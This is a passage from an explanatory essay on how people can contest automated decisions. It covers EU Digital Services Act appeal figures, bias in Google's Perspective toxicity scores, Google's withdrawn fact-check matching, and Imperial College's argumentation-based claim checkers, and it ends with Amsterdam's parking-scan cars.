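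Article 20 requires an internal complaint system that is free and open for at least six months after the decision. The platform may use software to process complaints, but it may not decide them by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. As written, this rules out Are's algorithmic judge. It doesn't guarantee the telephone call that workshop participants wanted or specify how much time staff must spend on a complaint.

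Finally, under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. These bodies handle removals, lost income from content, account suspensions and decisions to leave reported content online, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The person who brings the challenge may therefore be the target of a post that the platform refused to remove, not only someone whose own post was judged. The bodies' decisions do not bind the platform, but the user can still go to court.

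According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission enforces the rules for platforms that at least 10 percent of the EU's population visits each month, and national authorities enforce them for the rest. The Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of these platforms in August 2026. Platforms that break the rules risk fines of up to 6 percent of their global revenue.

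### Fifty million reversals

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission sees this as proof that arbitrary platform power in Europe is ending, according to heise online's *50 million times right*.

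A less favorable interpretation is that platforms made almost 50 million decisions that they could not defend on review. Both interpretations may be right. The 30 percent isn't the error rate for moderation as a whole, because it covers only decisions that were appealed, and people are presumably more likely to appeal decisions they believe are wrong. A news video restored after two weeks also counts as a reversal, although few people may still want to watch it.

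More recent figures look higher but are incomplete. The blog post *DSA appeals do they work* adds up the official transparency reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcome they disclosed. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not break down the results. If it rejected all of them, the overall rate would be about 28 percent. Platforms also define complaints differently, so the higher figure may not mean that appeals became more successful in 2025.

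Far fewer disputes go to an outside body. The best documented of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Courthouse News, and 43,000 in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The periods overlap by six months, so the number is clearly rising fast. Even so, this is roughly one case for every 1,900 internal appeals in an average year. Other certified bodies also take cases, but they would need to take a great many to change this ratio much.

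Users who do get that far often win. The centre overturned more than three quarters of the platform decisions it ruled on between November 2024 and August 2025, the period covered by its first report, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). In May 2026, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reported more than 1,700 cases in which the centre had found the platforms wrong, with the same problems recurring. The centre also found that suspected scams left online broke the platform's own rules in 86 percent of more than 1,000 cases.

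These rates are an even poorer guide to ordinary moderation than the internal ones, since only the most determined users go to an outside body. Platforms also don't always take part. According to The Public's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal*, which relays a BBC report, the centre handled 4,600 cases from people who said that Meta had wrongly suspended their accounts, and Meta supplied evidence in fewer than 100. Without that evidence, a reviewer can hardly tell a wrongly suspended artist from a fraudster who claims to be one. Even when a user wins because the platform stayed silent, the platform is free to ignore the result.

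The fees may weaken the system further. All eleven bodies now certified are free for users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards quantity, although the fees were supposed to encourage quality. The original hope was that paying for an outside "second opinion" would give the platform a reason to moderate better in the first place. If the platform pays the same when the body upholds its decision, it saves nothing on that case by having been right. It could still save money by making fewer mistakes and so provoking fewer disputes, and Sullivan and colleagues call for empirical research into the fees' effects. Charging users instead would deter people with good cases as well as bad ones, and AppealMod suggests that asking users a few questions might deter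 bad cases with less harm.

The Commission has meanwhile concentrated on making complaints easier to submit. On 30 November 2026, it made commitments by Meta legally binding, a year after preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram were in breach of the Act. Meta has four months to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The commitments allow Meta to avoid a fine. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers the improvements superficial because they do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

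## Toxicity filters and search rankings

The Digital Services Act helps users contest removals that a platform has told them about. But much of the software that handles language online runs without anyone being told. It scores comments before a moderator reads them, orders search results and picks the next video. In *Provocation*, Mitra (2021) asked how people might contest such software, and so brought contestability into natural language processing. Her paper is a five-page agenda for a workshop, with no system or experiments, and she hoped the participants would refine and extend her ideas.

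Her main example is Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reports that "I am a gay black woman" scored 0.87, while "I am a man" scored very low.

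### How "gay" came to count as toxic

A text classifier like Perspective learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier isn't given the meaning of any word, and according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), it often learns the simplest associations that predict the labels.

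In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for such associations in Jigsaw's own data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in their test data, roughly 370 of the 640 comments containing "gay", or 58 percent, were toxic. A classifier that raises the toxicity score whenever "gay" appears will therefore do better on this data than one that ignores the word.

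The labels were correct. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that Jigsaw had audited them before users found the problem, and that a second audit showed most comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. Someone contesting the training data could not have pointed to a wrong entry, because the fault was that harmless comments were missing.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They then tested the classifier on artificial sentences and summed the gaps between each identity term's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9, a reduction of less than a third, while adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. In a later test of Perspective, a polite sentence beginning "As a Black woman" scored 32 percent for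 toxicity, and the same sentence beginning "As a French man" scored 3 percent, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*.

### Many parties and no single decision

A dispute over a newspaper's comment filter involves more people than one over a therapist's score. Mitra lists the commenters, the moderator, the story's reporter and its editor, and they may want different things from the filter. The person complaining may also be the target of a comment that the filter missed. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, reports that the service gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

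It is also unclear whom a commenter should address, since Jigsaw supplies the score but the newspaper decides what to do with it. The *New York Times* used Jigsaw's models to assist human reviewers, so a high score did not necessarily lead to removal. Dixon and colleagues show that the effect of a biased score depends on how a site uses it. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, the bias silences people who write "gay". If it uses the scores to decide which comments moderators read first, those people's comments may be published sooner, while everyone else has to wait.

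Rankings are even harder to contest. Mitra's examples include a dubious news source that appears above a reputable one, and YouTube recommending more conspiracy videos to someone who has watched one anti-vaccine video. Someone whose comment was removed can ask for it back, but a ranking involves every page on the list and everyone who searches, and moving one page up moves another down. Searchers may not know what they missed, so they may never think to object.

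### Four questions about one removed comment

Mitra proposes four types of question that a contestable system should let users ask. Suppose a reader comments "I am a gay black woman and this affects my family" on a story about marriage law, and the site removes the comment. The scores below are invented.

| Form | The reader's question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did you remove my comment? | It scored 0.87, above our limit of 0.80, mainly because of the word "gay". |
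| Why not | Why did you not remove the reply telling people like me to keep quiet? | It scored 0.15, because it contains no words that are common in abuse. |
| What if | What would happen if I left out "gay"? | The score would fall to 0.40 and the comment would stay up. |
| How to | How can I get my comment published? | Leave out the words that describe you. |

All four questions ask for information without challenging the removal. "Why not" comes closest, because it compares two comments and suggests unequal treatment, but the site can answer it and leave both decisions as they are. The what-if answer is a counterfactual explanation and would be good evidence for a complaint. The how-to answer offers recourse, but in this case the advice is insulting. To contest the removal, the reader has to say something like "you should not have removed this, because I was describing myself", and somebody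 has to be able to act on it. Alternatively, software could take in her objection and recalculate the result, as some later claim checkers do.

The questions come from tools whose users had much more control over the software. Ko and Myers (2004), in *Designing the Whyline*, built a debugging tool for people who write simple 3D programs. One user was making a Pac-Man game and couldn't see why Pac failed to shrink when the ghost touched him. She chose "why didn't Pac resize" from a menu, and the tool traced the problem back to a big dot that Pac had eaten. In six matched situations, programmers with the tool found the cause nearly eight times faster than programmers without it, although only nine people took part. An answer was enough for these programmers because they could change the program themselves, which the newspaper's reader can't do. The other two kinds of question, "what if" and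 "how to", appear in research that Mitra also cites, by Brian Lim and colleagues, on explaining software that adapts to its surroundings.

Another of her models does let users disagree. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2011), in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, had people test a program that sorted messages by topic. The program highlighted the labels in which it had the lowest confidence, and users marked labels right or wrong with a tick or a cross. The program then copied each verdict to similar messages, so that ten minutes' work covered 117 messages on average, and 623 of 1,448 in a larger collection. Kulesza and colleagues call this testing and distinguish it from debugging, which means fixing the errors. A related paper, *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, is about letting users correct what such a program has learned.

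Mitra's list leaves out the tick and the cross, which let a user mark a label as right or wrong. There may be a good reason for this, because a person sorting her own messages can decide which label is right, while a commenter has no such authority over a newspaper's rules. But without some equivalent, the four questions can give the commenter only an explanation.

### The fact-checks that Google withdrew

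A real dispute about search results preceded Mitra's paper by three years. Lurie (2019), in *Considering Contestability in Automated Fact-Checking Systems*, applied contestability to two kinds of software that help fact-checkers. One kind picks out claims worth checking, but even in the most promising system, fewer than a quarter of the suggestions were good. Lurie proposed showing which features of a claim led to each suggestion, letting fact-checkers adjust the weight of those features, and giving them an easy way to disagree. Her users here are experts, like the therapists.

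The other kind matches published fact-checks to new articles that repeat the same claim, and the publishers of those articles are the most likely to object. From November 2017 to January 2018, Google showed a panel called Reviewed Claims when people searched for certain news publishers. It listed fact-checks of claims in the publisher's articles, and software had matched about half of them. Conservative outlets complained that Google was targeting them unfairly. They had no easy way to appeal, so they published angry articles, which the mainstream press picked up. Google first removed a few matches and then the whole feature, admitting that it could not deliver the quality it wanted.

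Lurie analysed twelve of these articles and found five complaints:

- the fact-check had not rated the claim false
- the article was satire
- the fact-check was about a different claim
- it concerned only a minor detail
- the article merely reported facts and made no broader political claim

Lurie thinks a robust appeals process could have resolved all but the last, which is about what fact-checking is for. This seems right for the first three, which a reviewer can settle by reading both texts. Whether a detail is minor is more a matter of judgement. An appeals process might also have saved the correct matches, which readers lost along with the wrong ones. But she wonders whether more visible appeals would make people trust fact-checkers less.

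### Three difficulties

Mitra expects contestability to cause problems of its own, some more serious than others. Too many options for objecting, for example, could distract users from the information they came for. Good design can solve most of this problem. Ko and Myers's menu listed only things that had changed or could have changed, and they kept improving the tool between participants. The tool helped with none of the first participant's three questions but with all five of the last participant's. Platforms have also tended to give users too little opportunity to object, as Meta did with its hard-to-reach reporting tool.

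Users who contest whatever they dislike hearing are harder to deal with. A search engine that gave way to them would reinforce what they already believe, and Mitra fears that answering each objection with an instant correction could backfire too. She also worries that users could easily introduce false "corrections" for search terms with little reliable material. If the software copied every verdict to similar items, as in the message-sorting study, a small group could do a lot of damage. But an objector's motive is a poor guide to whether the objection is right. The publishers in Lurie's study had an obvious interest in removing the fact-checks, and Google still conceded that its matching was not good enough. The danger is greatest when software acts on objections automatically, and it shrinks if someone checks them first, although someone then has to pay for the checking.

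The most serious difficulty is timing, because each successful challenge may change the system that the next person faces, and the system also changes for other reasons. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a log of changes or letting users keep an older version. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which researchers rescored a standard collection of text prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent.

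A commenter who appeals after such a change may win or lose because of a score that did not exist when the site removed her comment. European users have months to complain, which is long enough for a model to change. A site could solve this part of the problem by storing the score, threshold and model version with every removal. It would still have to decide whether a successful appeal binds the editor or whether the editor can contest it.

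### The appeals that existed in 2021

Just after naming Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, Mitra also wrote that no content moderation system let users appeal against a removal. This was wrong when she published it in April 2021. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, Bickert (2018) had announced that Facebook users could appeal against the removal of individual posts for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. She promised that a person would always do the review, typically within 24 hours. Facebook already accepted appeals over profiles, pages and groups. That same year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, credited YouTube and Reddit with an appeals process (EFF, 2018). By January 2021 Facebook's Oversight Board had received more than 150,000 appeals, according to The Next Web (2021), and had overturned four of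 the first five decisions it ruled on.

EFF found that in 2019 only four of 16 companies committed to telling users about every removal, and people can't appeal a removal they don't know about. These appeals also covered only the post, so users couldn't contest the classifier that had flagged it. Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions* reports that the Board's early recommendations included having a person handle appeals against automated moderation, which suggests that Bickert's promise of a human reviewer had lapsed in some cases by 2021.

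### After Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can still study its biases after it closes, but nobody will be able to test it on new sentences. They have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions it gave to raters. Without these, outsiders can measure Perspective's bias against African-American English but can't tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts.

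Some of Perspective's effects will continue after the tool is gone, because Google and DeepMind have reported using it to filter their language models' training text. Perspective flags African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content too often, so this filtering removes a larger share of that writing than of other writing. The writers received no notice and have no decision they could appeal.

Website operators are now starting to use large language models for moderation. With models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the operator writes the rule in ordinary words and supplies it with the comment. This could make moderation easier to contest than it was with Perspective, whose working rule was implicit in its labels and did not match the published definition. That definition required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but raters could apply the label if only one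 of these was true. If a site published its written rule, a commenter could argue that the rule is bad or that her comment doesn't break it. She could also download the model and test how it responds to a different wording.

However, a site may keep its rule private or change it without notice, and Hartmann and colleagues report that people track versions of these prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of models. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the company can change the model without changing its name. Whichever tool a site uses, a commenter's right to appeal still comes from the site or the law.

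Publishers had no complaints desk at Google, and little has since filled that gap in search. In 2019 Google was experimenting with a way to report errors in particular parts of its information boxes, and Lurie saw this as a possible model for appeals. When a search engine writes its own answer, the user can reply that the answer is wrong, and the engine may revise it. But the revision normally applies only to that user, and the next person who asks may get the same mistake. If the model accepts objections too easily, it also tells people what they already believe, as Mitra feared.

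## A claim checker that users can argue with

A user who tells a chatbot that its answer is wrong can't predict how it will respond. It may change its answer because her objection is good or merely because she insisted, or it may repeat the mistake. Researchers in the Computational Logic and Argumentation Group at Imperial College London have developed an alternative in which a language model supplies arguments for and against a claim, and a fixed formula turns them into a verdict. If the user changes an argument, the formula gives a new verdict, which she can check with a pocket calculator.

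This is literally built-in contestation. The system lets a user change the reasons for an output, whereas Mitra's four questions let her ask about the output.

### The case for formal arguments

The group set out its position in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper sorts earlier work on contestability by what people contest, who contests it, and how. The methods range from taking part in the design to studying logs and explanations. Nearly all of this work assumes a human challenger, but Leofante and colleagues would also allow one program to challenge another.

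They found many arguments for contestability but very few technical methods for processing an objection. In their scheme, a contestable system needs a way to explain its outputs and correct whatever a successful objection exposes. The challenger needs grounds for objecting, and the two sides need a way to interact.

Their example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. The system refuses an applicant who once took parental leave. If the bank tells her only that career breaks counted against her, she knows which fact mattered. If she can see the rule itself, she can object that parental leave shouldn't interrupt employment, and the bank can add an exception.

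Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents information as arguments that attack or support one another. An argumentation framework is a set of these arguments and the links between them, which a program uses to compute how strong a conclusion is. Leofante and colleagues think computational argumentation suits contestability because the explanation, the objection and the correction can all take the same form. They admit that combining the pieces into a complete system will need considerable engineering. All thirteen authors belong to the Imperial group, so the paper is more a research programme than a neutral comparison of methods.

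### From a claim to a verdict

The group's best-known system checks whether claims are true and works with any language model. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) call it an ArgLLM in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*.

1. Generating arguments. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it can't find a convincing one. In a deeper version it also writes an argument for and against each of these, which makes six arguments in all.
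2. Scoring them. A second prompt asks the model how confident it is that each argument is valid and makes a compelling case. The answer becomes the argument's base score, between 0 and 1. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at a score that the model gives it.
3. Calculating the claim's strength. A formula combines the scores, with no further help from the model.
4. Applying a threshold. If the final strength is above 0.5, the verdict is "true", and otherwise it is "false". The researchers picked 0.5 as a natural midpoint and did not tune it.

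The main formula is called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines all the attackers into a single number. If their strengths are a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, then

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

and A is 0 if there are no attackers. The supporters' strengths combine into S in the same way. A claim that starts at b then ends at

- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if the supporters are stronger
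- b − b(A − S) if the attackers are stronger
- b if they are equal.

Supporters therefore move the claim part of the way towards 1, and attackers move it part of the way towards 0.

Freedman and colleagues mention the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. One argument for it is that milk is a traditional remedy, and one against it is that no scientific study has confirmed the benefit. Suppose the supporting argument scores 0.6, the opposing argument scores 0.4 and the claim starts at 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The claim's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the verdict is "true".

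A user now objects that milk makes phlegm feel thicker, and her argument gets a score of 0.5. The two attackers together have a strength of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, 0.1 more than the supporter. The claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the verdict becomes "false".

Someone else might attack her objection by replying that a thicker feeling doesn't mean more phlegm. If this reply scores 0.6, the strength of her objection drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The attackers' combined strength is then 0.52, the claim rises to 0.54, and the verdict is "true" again. This is much like the exchange of argument and counter-argument in Diakopoulos's model, except that a threshold replaces the adjudicator.

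### What an objection is guaranteed to do

Freedman and colleagues prove two properties of DF-QuAD. First, raising the score of an argument that favours the claim never weakens the claim, and raising the score of one that opposes it never strengthens it. Second, adding an argument that favours the claim never weakens it, and adding one that opposes it never strengthens it. An argument can favour the claim indirectly by attacking an argument that attacks the claim, as the reply about phlegm does.

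A chatbot offers no such guarantee. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, though, because an objection can still leave the result unchanged. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, then A is 1, and adding more attackers has no effect.

Another formula, the quadratic energy model, avoids this. It adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' strengths to get a total E, then moves the claim's strength by a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the distance to 1 if E is positive, or to 0 if E is negative. The two properties then hold strictly, meaning that a stronger argument always makes a difference. In the milk example, the formula gives 0.52 before the user's objection and 0.46 after it, so she wins under either formula. The two formulas were almost equally accurate in tests.

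In a published example, the system wrongly labeled a claim false because of an attacking argument that had a score of 0.9 but contained a fallacy. Lowering the score to 0.5 was enough to correct the verdict.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, made from existing collections of questions and answers. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They compared the system with three simpler methods: asking the model whether the claim is true, asking how confident it is in the claim, and asking it to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought).

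The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the eight models they used, with one argument on each side.

| Claims and model | Direct question | Chain of thought | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model also scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
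| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Adding the second layer of arguments changed these results by at most four points. The researchers say the system performs comparably to chain of thought. That description is fair for the last column but not for the one before it, where the verdict depends on the arguments alone.

These models are now old. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) reports an independent test with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, such as which side won or whether Wikipedia's editors deleted an article. The model got 74.4 percent right when it answered directly, but the ArgLLM got 65.7 percent with one layer of arguments and 64.6 percent with two.

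They tested only the version with a neutral starting score, which may explain part of the gap. Their own method builds arguments from what each speaker in the debate said and takes its starting score from a separate model that specialises in decisions. It reached 78.4 percent, but only 74.8 percent with the starting score set to 0.5.

When Han and colleagues gave the language model the same arguments, links and scores and let it decide, accuracy was 75.1 percent, about three points lower than with the formula. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found a likely reason: language models only partly reproduce this kind of calculation when they read a debate, and the length of the debate and the order of the arguments affect their judgement. The ArgLLM's weakness therefore probably lies more in the arguments and scores the model produces than in the formula.

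### Working backwards from a desired result

A user may know what result she wants without knowing what to change. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) give every link between two arguments a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength that passes along it. An argument's base score expresses how believable it is, while the weight expresses how much it matters to the point it supports or attacks. The user's problem then becomes a mathematical one of finding weights that give the conclusion the strength she wants.

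Reweighting links can only move a conclusion's strength within a range. The strength is highest when every supporting link has a weight of 1 and every attacking link has a weight of 0. It is lowest when the conclusion's direct supporters are cut off and its direct attackers are as strong as possible. Yin and colleagues prove that every value between these limits is attainable. In the original milk example, before anyone objects, the range is 0.3 to 0.8. A user who wants the claim at 0.2 would have to add an argument or dispute a score.

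To find the right weights, their algorithm changes one weight by a tiny amount (0.00001), recalculates the conclusion's strength, and divides the change in strength by the change in weight. The result, called a gradient-based attribution, measures how sensitive the conclusion is to that link. After doing this for every link, the algorithm adjusts each weight in the direction that brings the conclusion's strength closer to the target, changing the weights of the most influential links the most. It repeats the process until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

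In the milk example, the attribution is 0.3 for the supporting link and −0.2 for the attacking one. Suppose both weights start at 1 and the user wants a score of 0.45. The attacking link's weight is already at its maximum, so the algorithm lowers the supporting link's weight to about 0.5. To get her score, the user would have to hold that tradition counts for only half as much as the system assumed. This is useful to know because she may decide that she doesn't believe it.

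The paper's example is a film recommender. A film has a strength of 0.827, and a user thinks it should be 0.3. The acting has the largest attribution, followed by the themes. Completely ignoring the acting lowers the film's strength only to 0.802, the themes matter less than the acting, and the one argument against the film, its writing, has a strength of only 0.02. Going by the published numbers, reweighting can't bring the film much below 0.78, which is still far above the 0.3 the user wants.

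Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated frameworks. Some resembled recommenders, with 10 to 100 arguments, and others resembled small neural networks, with up to 904 links. The algorithm reached the target every time, usually on the first attempt, and its average time never exceeded 12.5 seconds. The researchers always set the target halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths, so they knew a solution existed. The experiments show that the search works, but they involved no users or real decisions. The algorithm would work equally well for someone who wanted a false claim to come out true.

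### Whose reasons are they?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the output was produced. A model's step-by-step reasoning is often unfaithful, because the model can write down one set of reasons while something else determines its answer. The Imperial group argues that an ArgLLM's explanation is faithful by construction, because the formula calculates the verdict only from the arguments and scores shown on the screen.

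This is true of the calculation, but the model still produces the numbers that go into it. A user can see that an argument scored 0.9 without learning why. The scores strongly affect accuracy, as Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*. They compared asking the model directly for its confidence with three more elaborate methods. One of these, eccentricity, has the model write each argument ten times and treats disagreement among the versions as a sign of uncertainty. On TruthfulClaim, with GPT-4o mini and a neutral starting score, asking directly gave 75 percent accuracy, while eccentricity gave 51 percent, about the same as guessing. Asking directly was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 comparisons, although the researchers ran each only once and used fairly small models.

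The claim's starting score is a bigger problem for faithfulness. Freedman and colleagues' paper opens with the example claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. By the DF-QuAD formula, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the two arguments together added only 0.04. Without them, the verdict would still have been "true", because the starting score, which the model did not explain, was already high enough.

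Starting at 0.5 removes this opinion but lowers accuracy by 7 to 9 points in the table above. Operators therefore have to choose between a more accurate checker and one whose verdicts really depend on the arguments.

When checking a single claim, a user doesn't seem to need to know why the model wrote an argument in order to judge it. If the argument is fallacious, she can lower its score. This works less well if the model gives lower scores to arguments from a particular point of view, because she can't detect that from her own claim, just as a therapist couldn't detect CORE-MI's bias from her own report card.

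The guarantee of faithfulness also applies only when the formula makes the decision. If a bank used its usual credit model to refuse a loan and then had an ArgLLM write arguments about the refusal, even excellent arguments would not be the bank's reasons for refusing.

### Who decides whether an objection is sound?

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where people can use the system. The site shows the arguments as a tree, with a slider for the confidence in each one and buttons for adding supporting and attacking arguments. Users can also type information into a chat for the software to turn into arguments, or upload documents for it to draw on. The verdict updates to reflect their input.

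The formula doesn't check whether the user is right. In the milk example, two further objections scoring only 0.2 each would lower the claim's score to 0.492 and make the verdict "false". The second could repeat the first in different words, because the formula doesn't detect repetition. The two proven properties make it easier to change a verdict with weak objections, because they ensure that a bad objection can never count against the person who makes it.

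Whether users can overturn any verdict depends partly on the starting score. If the model had put the milk claim at 0.9 and the supporting argument stayed at 0.6, no number of objections to the claim could bring it below 0.54. The user would also have to attack the supporting argument or move its slider, so the more accurate version of the system is harder to contest.

This matters little to someone thinking through a question alone, who can fool only herself and can see exactly which assumption produced the result. It matters much more if the verdict is a label that other people will see, because a publisher that dislikes a fact-check could move a slider as easily as a reader who has found a real mistake. In court, each party argues its case but neither sets the weight of its own evidence, and a public claim checker would need a similar separation of roles. The model could score users' objections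 with the same prompt it uses for its own arguments, but it would then be scoring criticism of its own arguments. A human reviewer could score them instead, and would at least have a precise record of what the user disputes, which is more than most appeal forms provide. The current website is for single users and has no reviewer.

Another option is to rely on evidence. Han and colleagues tested a method in which a model scores the credibility of retrieved passages, and where two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline said it had, but the text of the same report attributed the tear to vomiting. The text scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the method rejected the headline and the language model correctly answered no. Without the method, it had answered yes. On the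 full set of questions the gain was small, from 78.2 to 80.3 percent. Such a system would presumably give little weight to a user's bare assertion, but a model would still decide which sources are credible.

### Corrections that reach the next case

A successful challenge to an ArgLLM changes only the challenged verdict. If someone else enters the same claim, the ArgLLM generates new arguments, which may repeat the mistake. Facebook similarly restored one man's name but kept suspending other people.

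*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system meant to solve this. ArgEval uses policy documents to build a general set of arguments about each possible decision in advance, and attaches a condition to each argument. For a particular case, it keeps only the arguments whose conditions are met. All cases share the same arguments, so a correction to an argument also applies to every later case that meets its condition.

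The researchers tried this on treatment advice for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients, and an oncologist helped write the rules that determined the right answers. For one patient, the system ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy too favourably. The researchers adjusted the scores of the arguments about the high dose. They also clarified two definitions, because the system had not accounted for the tumour's location deep in the brain, which made surgery unsuitable.

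These changes, made for a single patient, raised the share of acceptable recommendations across all patients from 80 to 88 percent. Asking the same language model directly also scored 88 percent. Dejl and colleagues deliberately chose a mediocre version of their system for this demonstration, and they knew the right answers when they made the corrections.

A doctor's wrong correction would spread as easily as a right one. An unsound objection in an ordinary ArgLLM spoils one verdict, but in ArgEval it could affect the treatment of other patients, so it matters more who may change the arguments.

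### Would people use it?

No published user study shows whether people can successfully contest an ArgLLM. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations, while Yin and colleagues and the ArgEval researchers left user studies to future work. The closest evidence comes from interfaces that show arguments or evidence but don't calculate a verdict from them.

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 204 people that compared a language model's reasons as text with the same reasons as an interactive map of supporting and opposing arguments. On verbal reasoning questions, which are closest to checking a claim, the map helped people trust the model when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. The benefit was larger for hard questions and for people who scored higher on analytical thinking. But participants found the map more tiring and less satisfying than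 text. On visual puzzles, people liked the map better than text but were worse at judging the model's answers with it. Wang and colleagues also warn that a neat diagram can make flawed reasoning look more credible than it is.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks a model's answers about academic papers into claims and evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used this interface, but relied on the model's answers about as much as before. Several were short of time and did little editing. Users of an ArgLLM have to do more than users of either interface, since they must find the weak argument, write an objection and decide how much it should count.

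## Algorithms in city enforcement

Amsterdam uses cars with cameras to check whether drivers have paid for parking. A driver who disagrees with a fine has to persuade someone at the city, whereas an ArgLLM's user can contest its output by moving a slider. Several organisations also had a part in the fine.

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, describe how the process worked when they studied it:

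1. An officer drives the camera car. Software reads the number plates and checks them against a national parking register.
2. If a car has no right to be there, its driver has five minutes to pay.
3. An inspector at the company that runs the system for the city looks at four photographs. He checks the plate and looks for a good excuse, such as unloading. If he isn't sure, he sends a colleague on a scooter.
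4. The municipal tax authority looks up the owner and sends the fine.

The owner then has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows her the photographs. She is better off than most Instagram users because she can see the evidence and a person has already looked at it. But photographs leave things out, so if she was helping her father up the stairs to his flat, the inspector saw only an empty car.

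Dutch designers have sketched ways to let drivers explain themselves earlier. In slides by the research group Civic Interaction Design (2024), the driver hears about the fine in real time and can debate a preliminary decision. Another sketch gives drivers five free minutes for unloading and a number to call if they need to explain. According to the slides, hire cars would remain a problem because the city has no phone number for the driver. *Reclaiming the human dimension in automated urban enforcement services*, which draws on design workshops about the scan cars, describes the aim as putting some "human inefficiency" back. These designs exist only on paper, so nobody knows how many fines they would prevent or how many drivers would give false explanations.

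### Five features and six practices

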